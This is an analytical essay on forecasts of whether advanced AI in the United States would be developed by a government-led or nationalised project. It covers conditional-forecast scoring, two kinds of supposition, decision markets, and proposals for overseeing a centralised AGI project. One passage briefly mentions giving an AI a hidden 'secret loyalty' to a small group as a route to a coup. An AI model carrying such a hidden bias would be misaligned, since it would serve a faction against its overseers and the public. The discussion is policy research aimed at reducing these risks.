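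The precedents suggest a probability of anywhere from 23 to 78 per cent for a government-led AI project, depending on which resemblance one thinks matters. Participants could set their own weights in an interactive tool, which gave 59 per cent with equal weights, and a 90 per cent interval of 21 to 88. There are reasons for a lower estimate. Few private firms can spend a noticeable fraction of national income on one project, so the megaproject class was likely to contain mostly government work, but several AI companies can now raise money on that scale. One participant also pointed out that government-led technology projects have become rarer since the Cold War.

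Participants gave a 90 per cent interval with every forecast. The organisers told them to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information one could gather, and to give a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain this forecaster's answer. A wide interval thus means that the participant thought more information could change the forecast a lot. The organisers defined the interval this way because a project will either be government-led or not, and no later event could show that its probability had been between 11 and 61 per cent.

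### The forecasts and the reasons for them

The average was 34 per cent, with an average interval of 11 to 61. The professional forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the policy experts 40. Three other ways of combining the answers did not change the results much, although one of them began by assuming that every probability was equally plausible, which pulled the results towards 50 per cent because there were so few answers.

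Participants who expected a government-led project mainly cited national security, especially the prospect of China catching up with or overtaking the United States. On the other side, four participants thought the government would prefer to support private companies, because of free-market principles or its own lack of expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might come within a few years, before a slow-moving government had set up a project. Three expected officials to acquire such a system only once it existed and they understood its strategic importance.

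The argument about speed shows how much the opening assumption matters. Suppose a participant gives a government-led project a 25 per cent chance if AIR-10 arrives before 2030 and a 50 per cent chance if it arrives between 2030 and 2035. If she thinks AIR-10 arrives early in 60 per cent of the cases she has been told to imagine, her forecast is 35 per cent. If she thinks it arrives early in 90 per cent, her forecast falls to 27.5 per cent. Two participants could therefore agree about how the government behaves and still give different forecasts because they disagree about how fast AI is advancing.

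The five subforms divide up the 34 per cent:

| Subform | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | the government coordinates or merges two or more laboratories | 14% |
| Private contractor | one company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory | one government laboratory does the whole project | 4% |
| Nationalisation | one private laboratory starts the project and one government laboratory finishes it | 4% |
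| Legal compulsion | the government forces one company to build the system | 3% |

Participants thought a consortium most likely, partly because the government would not want to choose between several strong companies, and partly because the definition is so broad that any two laboratories would qualify, whoever owns them. A contract came second because the companies are trying to build such a system anyway, would welcome the money, and might fear harsher treatment later if they refused. Participants thought government laboratories were too far behind in computing power and talent. Legal compulsion seemed mostly unnecessary because the companies already had reasons to cooperate, though five participants thought it would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

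The forecasts are reasonably consistent. For seven of the eleven participants, the forecasts for the five subforms added up exactly to the overall forecast. For three they were one point out, and for one they were eight points out. But consistency is only a minimal requirement, and the participants barely influenced one another. Eight raised their overall forecast after seeing the historical data, mostly by small amounts, and their first answers closely predicted their last ones (an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit). On average, their intervals stayed about as wide from beginning to end. Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the uncertainty is hard to resolve and that policy researchers should prepare for both government-led and private development. That seems right, although three hours is not long for people to change their minds.

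### Which takeovers count towards the 4 per cent

The 4 per cent in the table is the probability of a much narrower event than the United States nationalising an AI company, though an author could easily confuse the two. The study counts nationalisation only if it happens during a project, which it defines as the final push that produces AIR-10, from the start of the training run, through any later improvements, to the moment the system reaches the threshold.

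Suppose the government takes over a leading AI company in 2029. How the study would classify this depends on the timing and the details:

- If the company has not yet begun the decisive training run, and builds AIR-10 afterwards under state ownership, the case belongs under "government laboratory".
- If the run is under way and a government laboratory completes it, the case is nationalisation.
- If the company has already reached AIR-10, a private project built the system, and the case falls outside the 34 per cent altogether.
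- If the government takes over two companies and combines them, the case is a consortium.

The 4 per cent also includes events that few people would call nationalisation. The government could take only the half-trained model, finish it in its own laboratory and leave the company with its staff, its shareholders and its other products. That would count as nationalisation in the study because the project moved from a private laboratory to a government one.

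The chance of hard nationalisation in the ordinary sense might therefore be higher or lower than 4 per cent. Two participants gave a reason to think it is higher. They expected any nationalisation to come after a completed run had produced impressive results, since officials might not realise during the run that it would reach AIR-10. So traders elsewhere who put the chance of a particular company being nationalised at around 20 per cent are not necessarily contradicting the workshop.

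The choice of threshold has a similar effect. Several participants thought the government might care more about later, more powerful systems than about AIR-10, which one of them did not consider "the attention-grabbing one". A government that ignored AIR-10 but then took control of every later system would count in the study as having stayed out.

### One condition inside another

The participants put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46 per cent (53 among the experts and 40 among the forecasters). Four of them argued that national security would be the main reason to start such a project. Others thought the Energy Department had more suitable computers, or that military control would exclude the many foreign researchers at the leading laboratories. The military or an intelligence agency had controlled about 77 per cent of government-led projects in the historical cases, but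 Anderson-Samways and Delaney had not yet calculated this figure and so could not show it to the participants.

The 46 per cent assumes both that somebody first develops AIR-10 in the United States by 2035 and that a government-led project does it. Write A for the first assumption, G for a government-led project and M for military or intelligence control. The chance of a military- or intelligence-controlled project, given only A, is

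P(G and M | A) = P(G | A) × P(M | G and A) = 0.34 × 0.46 = 0.156

or about 16 per cent. Multiplying two averages can mislead when the same people give high answers to both questions, as the experts did here, but the effect is negligible in this case. The experts' own averages give about 21 per cent and the forecasters' 11, which combine to 16 again.

The 16 per cent still assumes A, that AIR-10 first appears in the United States by 2035. Removing that assumption requires multiplying by the probability of A, which the workshop's participants were not asked to estimate. If A has a probability of 50 per cent, there is about an 8 per cent chance that a military- or intelligence-controlled project builds the first AIR-10 in the United States by 2035. The chance is 17 per cent for any government-led project and 2 per cent for nationalisation in the study's sense. If A has a probability of 80 per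 cent, the three figures are 13, 27 and 3 per cent.

An author might write that the workshop found "a 46 per cent chance of military control of advanced AI", but that figure would be nearly six times too high for a reader who gives A an even chance. The mistake is easy to make. Several participants at first overlooked that the question assumed a government-led project, even though they were professional forecasters and policy experts who had read the definitions in advance, and the question opened with the word "conditional". Their early answers to it were therefore invalid. They had time to correct themselves before the final round, but a reader who sees the figure in a headline will not have that opportunity.

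### Forecasts that nobody may ever score

If 2035 passes without AIR-10, or another country builds it first, every answer from the workshop is void. If a private company builds it in the United States, the 34 per cent forecast can be scored but the control question is void. With A at 50 per cent, the chance that the control question's 46 per cent forecast can ever be scored is 0.5 × 0.34, or 17 per cent. A further question, about whether AI became safer after nationalisation in the study's sense, would have a 2 per cent chance of being scored.

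Metaculus lets people forecast in pairs, once assuming that an event happens and once assuming that it does not. Only the forecast whose assumption comes true is scored, as Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains. In one pair, Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*, twelve forecasters predicted when AI systems would become capable of developing AI software. They gave July 2028 if the United States limited how much computing power individuals or companies could have, and April 2027 if it did not. The government imposed no such limit before the deadline, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast.

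A policy analyst would have wanted to know the difference between the two dates. The forecasters associated restrictions with a delay of about fifteen months, and no later event can show whether they were right. If AI systems reach the milestone in April 2027, that will confirm only the forecast for a world without restrictions.

In Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023), 80 forecasters gave the condition a 0.1 per cent chance. Anybody who thought carefully about the world with restrictions could therefore expect very little reward, which can be calculated with a simple scoring rule.

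Let the outcome count as 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, and let a forecaster's penalty be the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose the event has an 80 per cent chance if the condition holds. A lazy forecaster who writes down 50 per cent gets a penalty of 0.25 either way. A diligent one who works out the 80 per cent has an expected penalty of

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

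so diligence is worth 0.09 points whenever the question receives a score. If it receives a score only when the condition holds, the expected reward for diligence is

P(condition) × 0.09

With a prize of 1,000 dollars per point, a forecaster can expect to gain 90 dollars from diligence if the condition is certain, 3.60 dollars if it has a 4 per cent chance, and 9 cents if it has a 0.1 per cent chance. Other scoring rules give different amounts, but all are proportional to the probability of the condition.

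Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, because scaling every penalty by the same factor does not change which forecast has the lowest, just as a refund does not change the fair price of a bet. But misreporting costs less when the condition is unlikely. A forecaster who believes 80 per cent and writes 10, perhaps to make a policy look bad, loses an expected 490 dollars if the condition is certain and 49 cents if it has a 0.1 per cent chance. A site that wants to learn how well people forecast under unlikely conditions also needs many questions. If each condition has a 4 per cent chance, the site would have to ask 750 questions to expect 30 scored answers.

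One way around this is to reward forecasters for something that does not depend on the condition. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose paying them to predict other forecasters' judgements on questions whose answers will come too late or never. This gives forecasters a reason to work hard again, but if all the good forecasters make the same mistake, it also rewards others for making it.

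### What is known about accuracy

There is little evidence that the workshop's method works for forecasts this far ahead. Anderson-Samways and Delaney found two studies suggesting that the Delphi method can be accurate over decades, but IDEA is too new for anyone to have checked whether it is. The best forecasters have shown their accuracy mainly on questions that close within about a year. All of this evidence concerns ordinary forecasts, and conditional forecasts add a further difficulty.

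Das, in *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary company whose staff have very high morale, very little training and incompetent managers. An expert who cannot recall such a company has to imagine one to say how efficient it would be, and he must first revise his ideas about how companies work so that high morale no longer seems strange there. Das expects this to produce more confusion than insight, and advises against asking such questions. A participant who believes American politics rules out nationalisation has a similar problem when told to assume it. She first has to decide what changed, and a war would lead to very different nationalised laboratories than a financial crisis would.

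Careful wording can help with conditions that are merely rare. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, needed about a thousand probabilities from two cancer specialists for part of a computer model of oesophageal cancer, which is uncommon in the Netherlands. They first asked the doctors to picture a hundred patients with a particular combination of features and say how many would show another feature, which the doctors found very hard, if not impossible. When the researchers instead described a single patient in plain words and asked how likely the further feature was, the doctors comfortably gave 150 to 200 answers an hour. Their speed and comfort do not show that the answers were accurate, and the researchers treated them as rough first estimates. The descriptions also reminded the doctors of real patients, while forecasters have no past case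 of a nationalised AI laboratory to recall.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues relied on conditional forecasts in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, though they acknowledge that it is not known whether people make such forecasts accurately. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) about which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They used the answers to write 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what chance of extinction they would give if it did or did not happen.

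Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. "Informative" here means how much the forecasters expected the answers to change their minds, not whether the changes would be in the right direction. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again from 2030, when the first answers come in. That would show whether people can predict their own reactions, but it would not settle the question of extinction by 2100.

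Their measure also multiplies how much an event would change a forecast by the probability of the event, so an event that would transform the forecast but is very unlikely gets a low value. They told interviewees to name events with at least a 10 per cent chance, sometimes assuming that an earlier event in the tree had already occurred. A sequence of three such events can have a probability of only 0.1 per cent.

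The superforecasters often began with probabilities that could not all be true. For example, suppose somebody gives an outcome a 10 per cent chance overall, a condition a 50 per cent chance, and the outcome a 30 per cent chance if the condition holds. The chance of both happening is then 15 per cent, which is more than the outcome's overall chance. An analyst can detect this mistake because the condition is fairly likely. If the condition had only a 4 per cent chance, the outcome could have any chance from 0 to 100 per cent given the condition and still have a 10 per cent chance overall. This check therefore cannot rule out any conclusion about an unlikely premise, as long as the premise is less likely than the outcome.

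IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran a programme on counterfactual forecasts called *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. These forecasts are statements about what would have happened in different circumstances. Intelligence agencies rely on them whenever they conclude that another method would have prevented a failure. According to IARPA, nobody had systematically studied how to improve them. Because history can't be rerun, the programme had hundreds of people predict what would happen in complex simulations.

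A simulation solves the problem of annulled questions, because researchers can change one event, however improbable, and rerun the simulation to see the result. But this tests what the change causes, which a conditional forecast does not estimate. The simulated worlds are also small and have fixed rules.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports on an IARPA-funded counterfactual forecasting competition. Teams of three spent twelve hours over six days analysing one of five simulations, which included the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi, and answered 18 questions about what would have happened if something had gone differently. The researchers compared ways of combining the teammates' answers. Including each person's earlier forecasts as well as the final one worked best, but it improved the error score by only 0.0066. The paper does not report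 how accurate the teams were overall, so the results do not show whether people are good at counterfactual forecasting.

Giving more weight to teammates who had been accurate about factual outcomes made the teams' answers worse by 0.0019, a difference too small to prove anything. It is still relevant to the workshop, because Anderson-Samways and Delaney recruited people for their strong records on ordinary questions, and it is unclear how reliable that makes their answers to the question on military control.

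## Forethought's comparison of one AGI project with several

The workshop's 34 per cent forecast does not cover whether a government-led project would be good. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, addresses a closely related question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote the comparison, last updated it in March 2025 and describe it as a rough research note.

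They define centralisation as either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. By "Western" they mostly mean American, because they don't expect any serious developers outside the United States and China in the near future. Centralising would require substantial involvement by the US government, which might in effect nationalise the project, though they think milder forms of control are more likely. In a reply to a reader, one of them added that centralisation means that only one project does pre-training, the long first stage of building a model. If several companies need official approval for each large training run, AI development is heavily regulated but not centralised. Nationalising one of five leading laboratories and leaving the other four alone would not be centralisation either.

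### Racing, power and security

When several projects compete, each has a reason to move fast and neglect safety. A single project would have no Western rivals, although teams inside it might still compete. Removing rivals would improve safety less if regulation would have restrained them anyway. Competition can also favour safety, because companies have an incentive to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and they may build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

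The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a country with a long lead has less reason to hurry. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to slow down at the crucial stage between human-level and superhuman AI. But China might pool its own resources in response. If the United States gained six months by centralising and China gained eight, the American lead would shrink by two months. China might also try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to slow the project down. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could use up the time gained by pooling. And if the government had created the project to beat China, it might find a pause politically difficult even with a long lead.

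Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that centralisation would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any one of several, and no Western competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The public would probably get worse access to advanced AI, since competition drives companies to sell better products sooner and more cheaply. The project would also become more closely tied to the government, because the president can give each project more attention when there are fewer of them. All of this would make a coup easier. For example, there would be fewer outside experts to notice if somebody gave the AI a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden bias towards a small group.

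The government could limit the danger by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians. But a very powerful project might get these policies removed. If there were several projects, a company that stopped selling its best models would lose customers to its competitors, whatever the policy was. Centralising would spread power more widely in one scenario, where several fast American projects would have let the United States dominate the world but a slower single project might allow China to keep up. Davidson and Hadshar give this scenario little weight because it requires too many things to be true at once.

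The main information security worry is the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with. In one reader's example, which uses invented numbers, hackers have a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a central project. If there are three projects, hackers divide their efforts and have a 33 per cent chance against each, so their chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent. This assumes that the three attempts are independent. If all three projects relied on the same supplier and hackers could only get in through that supplier, the chance would be 33 per cent, and three projects would be safer than one.

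One author replied to a similar objection that what matters is whether security is good enough, and that the US government could probably provide very strong security for two to five projects. A central project could also be larger than the projects it replaced. Three laboratories with 100 employees each would have 300 people who might leak secrets, while a government crash programme might employ 1,000. Centralising would probably make the model weights harder to steal and more tempting to thieves. Davidson and Hadshar think the added difficulty would deter most thieves, but possibly not China, which has more skill and stronger motives than the others.

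### The verdict, and the claim that centralisation is inevitable

Forethought concludes that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. It tentatively guesses that centralising would be net bad, because it expects centralising to concentrate power and doubts that centralising would do much to reduce racing or theft.

This guess depends partly on how the paper weighs different dangers. It puts the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10 per cent. Somebody who puts it at 50 per cent might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to reduce it, but only if they believed that centralising would do so. The paper acknowledges that it could be wrong about this, because regulation might fail to restrain competing companies, or China might lack the computing power to respond. One of its authors later wrote that two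 projects are probably better than either one or six, so treating "several projects" as a single alternative can be misleading.

In an appendix they discuss a common argument for centralising now. Its proponents say that centralisation will happen sooner or later, and that if it will, it is better to start working towards a good version early. The authors reply, "We agree with the conditional but don't think that centralization is inevitable." They reject three reasons for thinking it is:

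- **Cost.** Training may become too expensive for more than one project. But if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and still make a profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies.
- **An unbeatable lead.** The leading project may use AI to automate its research and leave everybody else behind. But the government could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power.
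- **National security.** The government will probably want to be heavily involved. But it can do this through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies.

These replies make centralisation less certain, but the argument they answer can hold even if centralisation is avoidable. Suppose we score a world with several projects at 0, a well-designed single project at −2 and a badly designed one at −10. If advocates push for a well-designed single project now and succeed, the score is −2. If they do nothing, and a badly designed project follows with probability p, the expected score is −10p. Pushing is better whenever p is above 20 per cent. A better objection is that advocates may be able to improve the design of any future project without making one more likely.

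### Two ways of supposing

To judge what would happen "if there were one project", we have to imagine that there is one. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey described how to do this in a footnote that *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual* discusses. He wrote that two people who are unsure about p and argue about whether q will follow are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and arguing on that basis". In what philosophers now call the Ramsey test, we judge "if p, then q" by adding p to our beliefs, changing the others as little as possible to make room for it, and seeing how strongly we then believe q.

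There is more than one way to change our beliefs as little as possible. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) contrasts two, using a well-known example about President Kennedy's assassination. If we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, we ask what we would believe if we learned that Oswald was innocent. Kennedy was certainly shot, so somebody else must have done it. If we suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, we ask how things would have gone if a "local miracle" or "ideal intervention" had stopped him. Kennedy would then presumably have left Dallas unharmed.

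We can call these supposing as evidence and supposing as an intervention. The difference also matters for government decisions, as an example from Schwarz's *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance* shows. Without the bailout in the financial crisis, several banks would very probably have failed. But if a customer whose bank is still open learns that there was no bailout, she should conclude that the bank survived without one.

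The two kinds of supposition call for different calculations. Supposing as evidence uses the familiar P(X|N), which drops every possibility in which N is false and scales up the rest in proportion. For supposing as an intervention, the American philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule called imaging. Each possibility in which N is false passes its probability to the most similar possibility in which N is true. As Eva and colleagues present it, a possibility w in which N is true ends up with

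P(w) + the sum of P(v) for every v in which N is false and whose closest N-possibility is w

A peaceful world without nationalisation thus becomes a peaceful world with nationalisation. Decision theorists disagree about which kind of supposition should guide a choice. Evidential decision theory evaluates an option by what an agent would expect on learning that they had chosen it, while causal decision theory evaluates it by what choosing it would cause.

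Lewis's rule needs a standard of similarity but does not provide one. Schwarz calls the analysis "fairly empty, and therefore fairly safe". *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) shows why this matters for the more general versions of imaging, which can spread probability over several possibilities. Without further restrictions, they can change our beliefs about what happened before the supposed event. The paper's remedy is to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, delete the arrows that lead into the supposed event, and then set the event as having happened. This changes the event's effects without changing its causes.

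Their example is a fire alarm in an office where the chance of a fire is 0.5 per cent. The alarm has a 98 per cent chance of going off if there is a fire and a 15 per cent chance if there is none. If Alice supposes that the alarm goes off and treats this as evidence, the chance of a fire rises to 3.2 per cent. If she supposes that a malfunction sets it off whether or not there is a fire, the chance stays at 0.5 per cent. Either way, she should put the chance that people leave the building at 98 per cent.

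Grammar doesn't reliably show which kind of supposition a writer means. "If the flag had been up, the King would have been in the castle" sounds like the second sentence about Oswald, but raising the flag would not bring the King to the castle. *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual* argues that Ramsey had no use for the grammatical distinction and that modern theories may not need it either. A writer on nationalisation therefore can't make the meaning clear just by choosing "if it happens" or "if it happened".

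### A takeover in a crisis

A government takeover of AI development is evidence of a security crisis only if such a crisis prompted it, rather than a choice made in calm conditions. A link between crises and takeovers is plausible, since participants in the forecasting workshop thought coercion was more likely if the United States seemed to be losing a race.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a crisis. The government nationalises AI development with probability 0.3 in a crisis and 0.01 otherwise, so the probability of nationalisation is

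P(N) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039

or about 4 per cent. Suppose also that nationalisation makes AI safer in all circumstances. It cuts the risk of disaster from 50 to 40 per cent in a crisis, and from 10 to 8 per cent in calm conditions.

The table shows how the two kinds of supposition redistribute the probabilities.

| Possibility | Before supposing anything | Nationalisation supposed as evidence | Nationalisation supposed as an intervention |
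|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, nationalisation | 3.0% | 76.9% | 10% |
| Crisis, no nationalisation | 7.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Calm, nationalisation | 0.9% | 23.1% | 90% |
| Calm, no nationalisation | 89.1% | 0 | 0 |
| **Risk of disaster** | **13.7%** | **32.6%** | **11.2%** |

Someone who learns only that the government has nationalised AI development should think there is probably a crisis. The risk of disaster is then 0.769 × 0.4 + 0.231 × 0.08, or about 33 per cent. Someone who learns only that the government has not nationalised it should put the risk at 13 per cent. On these figures alone, nationalisation seems to make disaster two and a half times as likely, even though it lowers the risk by a fifth in every situation.

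To isolate the effect of nationalisation, we can hold the chance of a crisis at 10 per cent. If somebody imposes nationalisation whether or not there is a crisis, the risk is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 11.2 per cent. If somebody prevents it in both cases, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 14 per cent. A campaigner who wants to know whether nationalisation would help should compare these two risks.

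The 33 per cent is still the right figure for an official planning for the day after a takeover, who should expect to be working in the middle of a crisis. It is also needed to calculate the overall probability of 13.7 per cent in the table (0.326 × 0.039 + 0.129 × 0.961). An official who already knows there is a crisis needs neither comparison, because her choice is between 50 and 40 per cent.

Two analysts could agree on every number in the example and still disagree about the sentence "if AI were nationalised, disaster would be more likely", with one citing the 33 per cent figure to defend it and the other citing the 11.2 per cent figure to dispute it.

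### Why somebody would create the project

Davidson and Hadshar ask whether centralising would be a good idea. This question is about the decision's effects, so it calls for supposing centralisation as an intervention. But some of their reasoning depends on why the government would centralise. They expect racing with China to intensify, and a pause to become harder, partly because they expect the government to create the project to beat China.

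A reader pointed out that the purpose could instead be to make the technology safe, and that this would affect several of the paper's conclusions. One author agreed that this would matter, but thought the motive much less likely, given how much people already talk about beating China.

An analyst who supposes the project as an intervention still has to consider its motive, even though supposing a malfunction removes the fire from consideration. A project with no purpose is hard to imagine, and the purpose affects how its managers behave and how China reacts. In the same discussion, an author argued that Chinese officials who saw a central American project would have more reason to believe that AGI matters above everything else and that the United States intends to dominate. Those officials would be treating the project as evidence, and what they infer will depend on the motive they think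 they see. Their reaction would still be an effect of the project, so the analyst has to include it even when supposing the project as an intervention.

The answer then depends on how likely each motive is. Suppose a project created to beat China would raise the risk of disaster by three percentage points, while one created for safety would lower it by five. Centralising reduces the risk on average only if the chance of the safety motive is above 37.5 per cent. A president who can choose the project's purpose may reasonably consider only the safety-motivated project, but an outside campaigner can't choose and should consider what the government would probably do once persuaded to centralise.

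Davidson and Hadshar observe that a government that can run one project well can probably also regulate several well, so good versions of both arrangements are likely to go together. An analyst who compares an excellent central project with badly regulated companies is therefore crediting centralisation with benefits that come from the government's competence.

### The dispute over decision markets

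People who design prediction markets have had a similar dispute. In a decision market, traders bet on an outcome under each option a government is considering, and the organisers refund bets on the options it rejects. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that governments should use such markets to choose policies.

The blogger Dynomight objects that the prices are ordinary conditional probabilities, so they show what traders would expect on learning of the decision, which may differ from what the decision would cause. In the example above, a ticket that pays one dollar if disaster occurs would cost 33 cents conditional on nationalisation and 13 cents conditional on no nationalisation. A government that followed these prices would reject nationalisation, even though nationalisation lowers the risk both in a crisis and in calm conditions.

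Hanson accepts that this can happen but considers it a minor flaw with practical remedies. The bias arises when the decision reveals something that traders do not know. If they can all see a crisis just before the government decides, the prices will be 40 cents with nationalisation and 50 without, and will indicate the right decision. He therefore suggests letting officials and their advisers trade, so that prices reflect their private information, and making sure traders know when the decision is about to be made.

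These remedies help much more when a government is about to decide than when somebody wants to know in 2026 what nationalisation in 2030 would do. Nobody yet knows whether there will be a crisis in 2030, including the officials who might trade, so the price of a bet on disaster after nationalisation has to reflect the chance that a crisis caused the nationalisation.

The Metaculus forecasts about limits on computing power may have the same bias. Forecasters associated such limits with a delay of about fifteen months. But if governments are more likely to impose limits when AI is advancing alarmingly fast, the forecasters were comparing a fast-moving world with limits to a slower one without them. In that case, the limits themselves might cause a delay of more than fifteen months.

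As another remedy, Hanson has suggested making some decisions at random, since a random decision is not evidence of a crisis. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the government decides by tossing a coin, and otherwise it behaves as before. If the organisers refund all bets except those on decisions made by coin toss, the prices are 11.2 and 14 cents, which is the comparison the campaigner needed. If they let the other bets stand as well, the prices are 24 cents with nationalisation and 13 without, so nationalisation still looks worse. A city could perhaps toss a coin to choose between two bus routes, but it is hard to imagine a government doing so to decide who owns its AI companies.

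Dynomight's criticism therefore seems correct for long-range forecasts about nationalisation, while Hanson's reply is stronger for imminent decisions whose circumstances are public. Both could still be right about probability.

### Revising the beliefs that made the premise unlikely

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a related mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Somebody divides an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities and gets a tiny number. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate in August 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best an even chance of surviving each, but Trump won the nomination in 2016.

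Yudkowsky warns that each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and that people rarely adjust their beliefs enough when they make that assumption. If Trump has survived five stages, forecasters who expected him to collapse should suspect that they were wrong about the voters and raise his chance of surviving the sixth above their original 50 per cent.

The size of the error can be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a candidate is strong, with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 20 per cent chance. Considered separately, each stage has a probability of 50 per cent, and six of them multiply to 1.6 per cent. But the actual probability of surviving all six is

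0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ = 0.131

or 13 per cent, about eight times as high. Surviving the first stage raises the chance of surviving the second to 68 per cent, and by the last stage the candidate is almost certainly a strong one.

The same warning applies to an analyst who works out the consequences of nationalisation while thinking it unlikely. She may think it unlikely because she believes officials are slow and favour free markets. If she keeps these beliefs when she assumes nationalisation has happened, she may conclude that slow officials would run the laboratory badly. But officials who have just taken over a trillion-dollar company may be faster and more determined than she thought. In the crisis example, the same mistake would be to assume nationalisation has happened but leave the chance of a crisis at 10 per cent instead of raising it to 77.

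Yudkowsky's point holds when an analyst treats a supposition as evidence, but not in the same way when she treats it as an intervention, where she is meant to leave the causes as they were. If she wants to know what would happen if today's officials took over a laboratory, she should keep her view that they are slow, because the answer depends on their speed. The same choice arises with Das's imaginary company, which has high morale and incompetent managers. An expert can ask what such a company would usually be like, or what would happen if somebody raised morale in a company he already knows.

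Even when a premise is treated as evidence, the amount of revision does not depend on how unlikely the premise is. In the crisis example, nationalisation is strong evidence of a crisis because it is 30 times as probable in a crisis as in calm conditions. If both probabilities were ten times smaller, at 0.03 and 0.001, nationalisation would have only a 0.4 per cent chance overall, but it would still raise the probability of a crisis to 77 per cent. If nationalisation were equally improbable in both conditions, as it would be if it came about by pure luck, it would not be evidence of a crisis and would require no revision.

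Revision does not always make the next step more likely. A government that had used up its political support on acquiring a laboratory might have little left for imposing unpopular safety rules on it. Multiplying the probabilities is also correct if the forecaster has already estimated each step on the assumption that the previous ones happened. Raising the product would then count the same evidence twice. A critic of such an estimate has to say which belief the forecaster failed to revise and how much difference it makes.

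## Plans for a centralised project that may never exist

Forethought's comparison of one AGI project with several is most useful to people deciding whether to centralise. If the US government centralises anyway, its officials will need advice on how to run a single project without causing a disaster. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) supposes that the government has moved AGI development into one project under its direct control, and asks what would make that project less dangerous.

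She writes that experts disagree about how likely this is, "but if it is plausible, it warrants analysis". She gives no probability and takes no position on whether centralisation would be a good idea. She favours planning because, in her view, a careless project could damage national security more than the current arrangement does.

She also sketches how her premise could come true. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept contracts for national defence and can control the distribution of the materials those contracts need. A government might use the Act to reserve so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people disagree about whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The companies would still have private owners, so this would be centralisation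 without hard nationalisation. The forecasting workshop's results don't provide a probability for her premise, because the government-led projects it considered could have private competitors.

### What the project would look like

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to keep measuring how hard it is to align powerful AI, to stay ready to give up the rush to AGI, and to decide early what it would do after succeeding. She then proposes seven "safety features", which she developed with the help of expert interviews.

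Some of her proposals are meant to get bad news to the project's leadership. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing power behind a model rises by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous capabilities. For emergencies, she would adapt CRITIC, a system American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with their managers could stay anonymous by sending a representative to argue for them.

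The plan would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. To guard against sabotage, a pause of more than an hour would need approval from senior staff. A civilian board of technical experts would make the final decision, and would also vote before the project began training a large model, used it internally or gave it wider access to other systems. To win the vote, staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Hastings-Woodhouse partly models this board on the one that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The Energy Department has to answer that board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas she wants Congress to make the AGI board's decisions binding.

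The project would also have internal auditors and a separate team that only estimates risk, so that the people who decide which risks to take don't also measure them. A government office would track foreign progress and prepare for five crises: a pause in the American project, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of model weights, and a coup by people inside the project. A research programme would develop ways to verify an international agreement on AI. The project would limit how much AI could speed up its own development, because if AI made the work thirty times faster, people might need thirty times as many hours to review it.

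Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that some or all of these features could reduce the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI or from its misuse. This conclusion is conditional and covers only those two dangers. She thinks the concentration of power deserves serious attention but leaves it outside her scope, so somebody could accept everything she recommends and still think the project would be a disaster.

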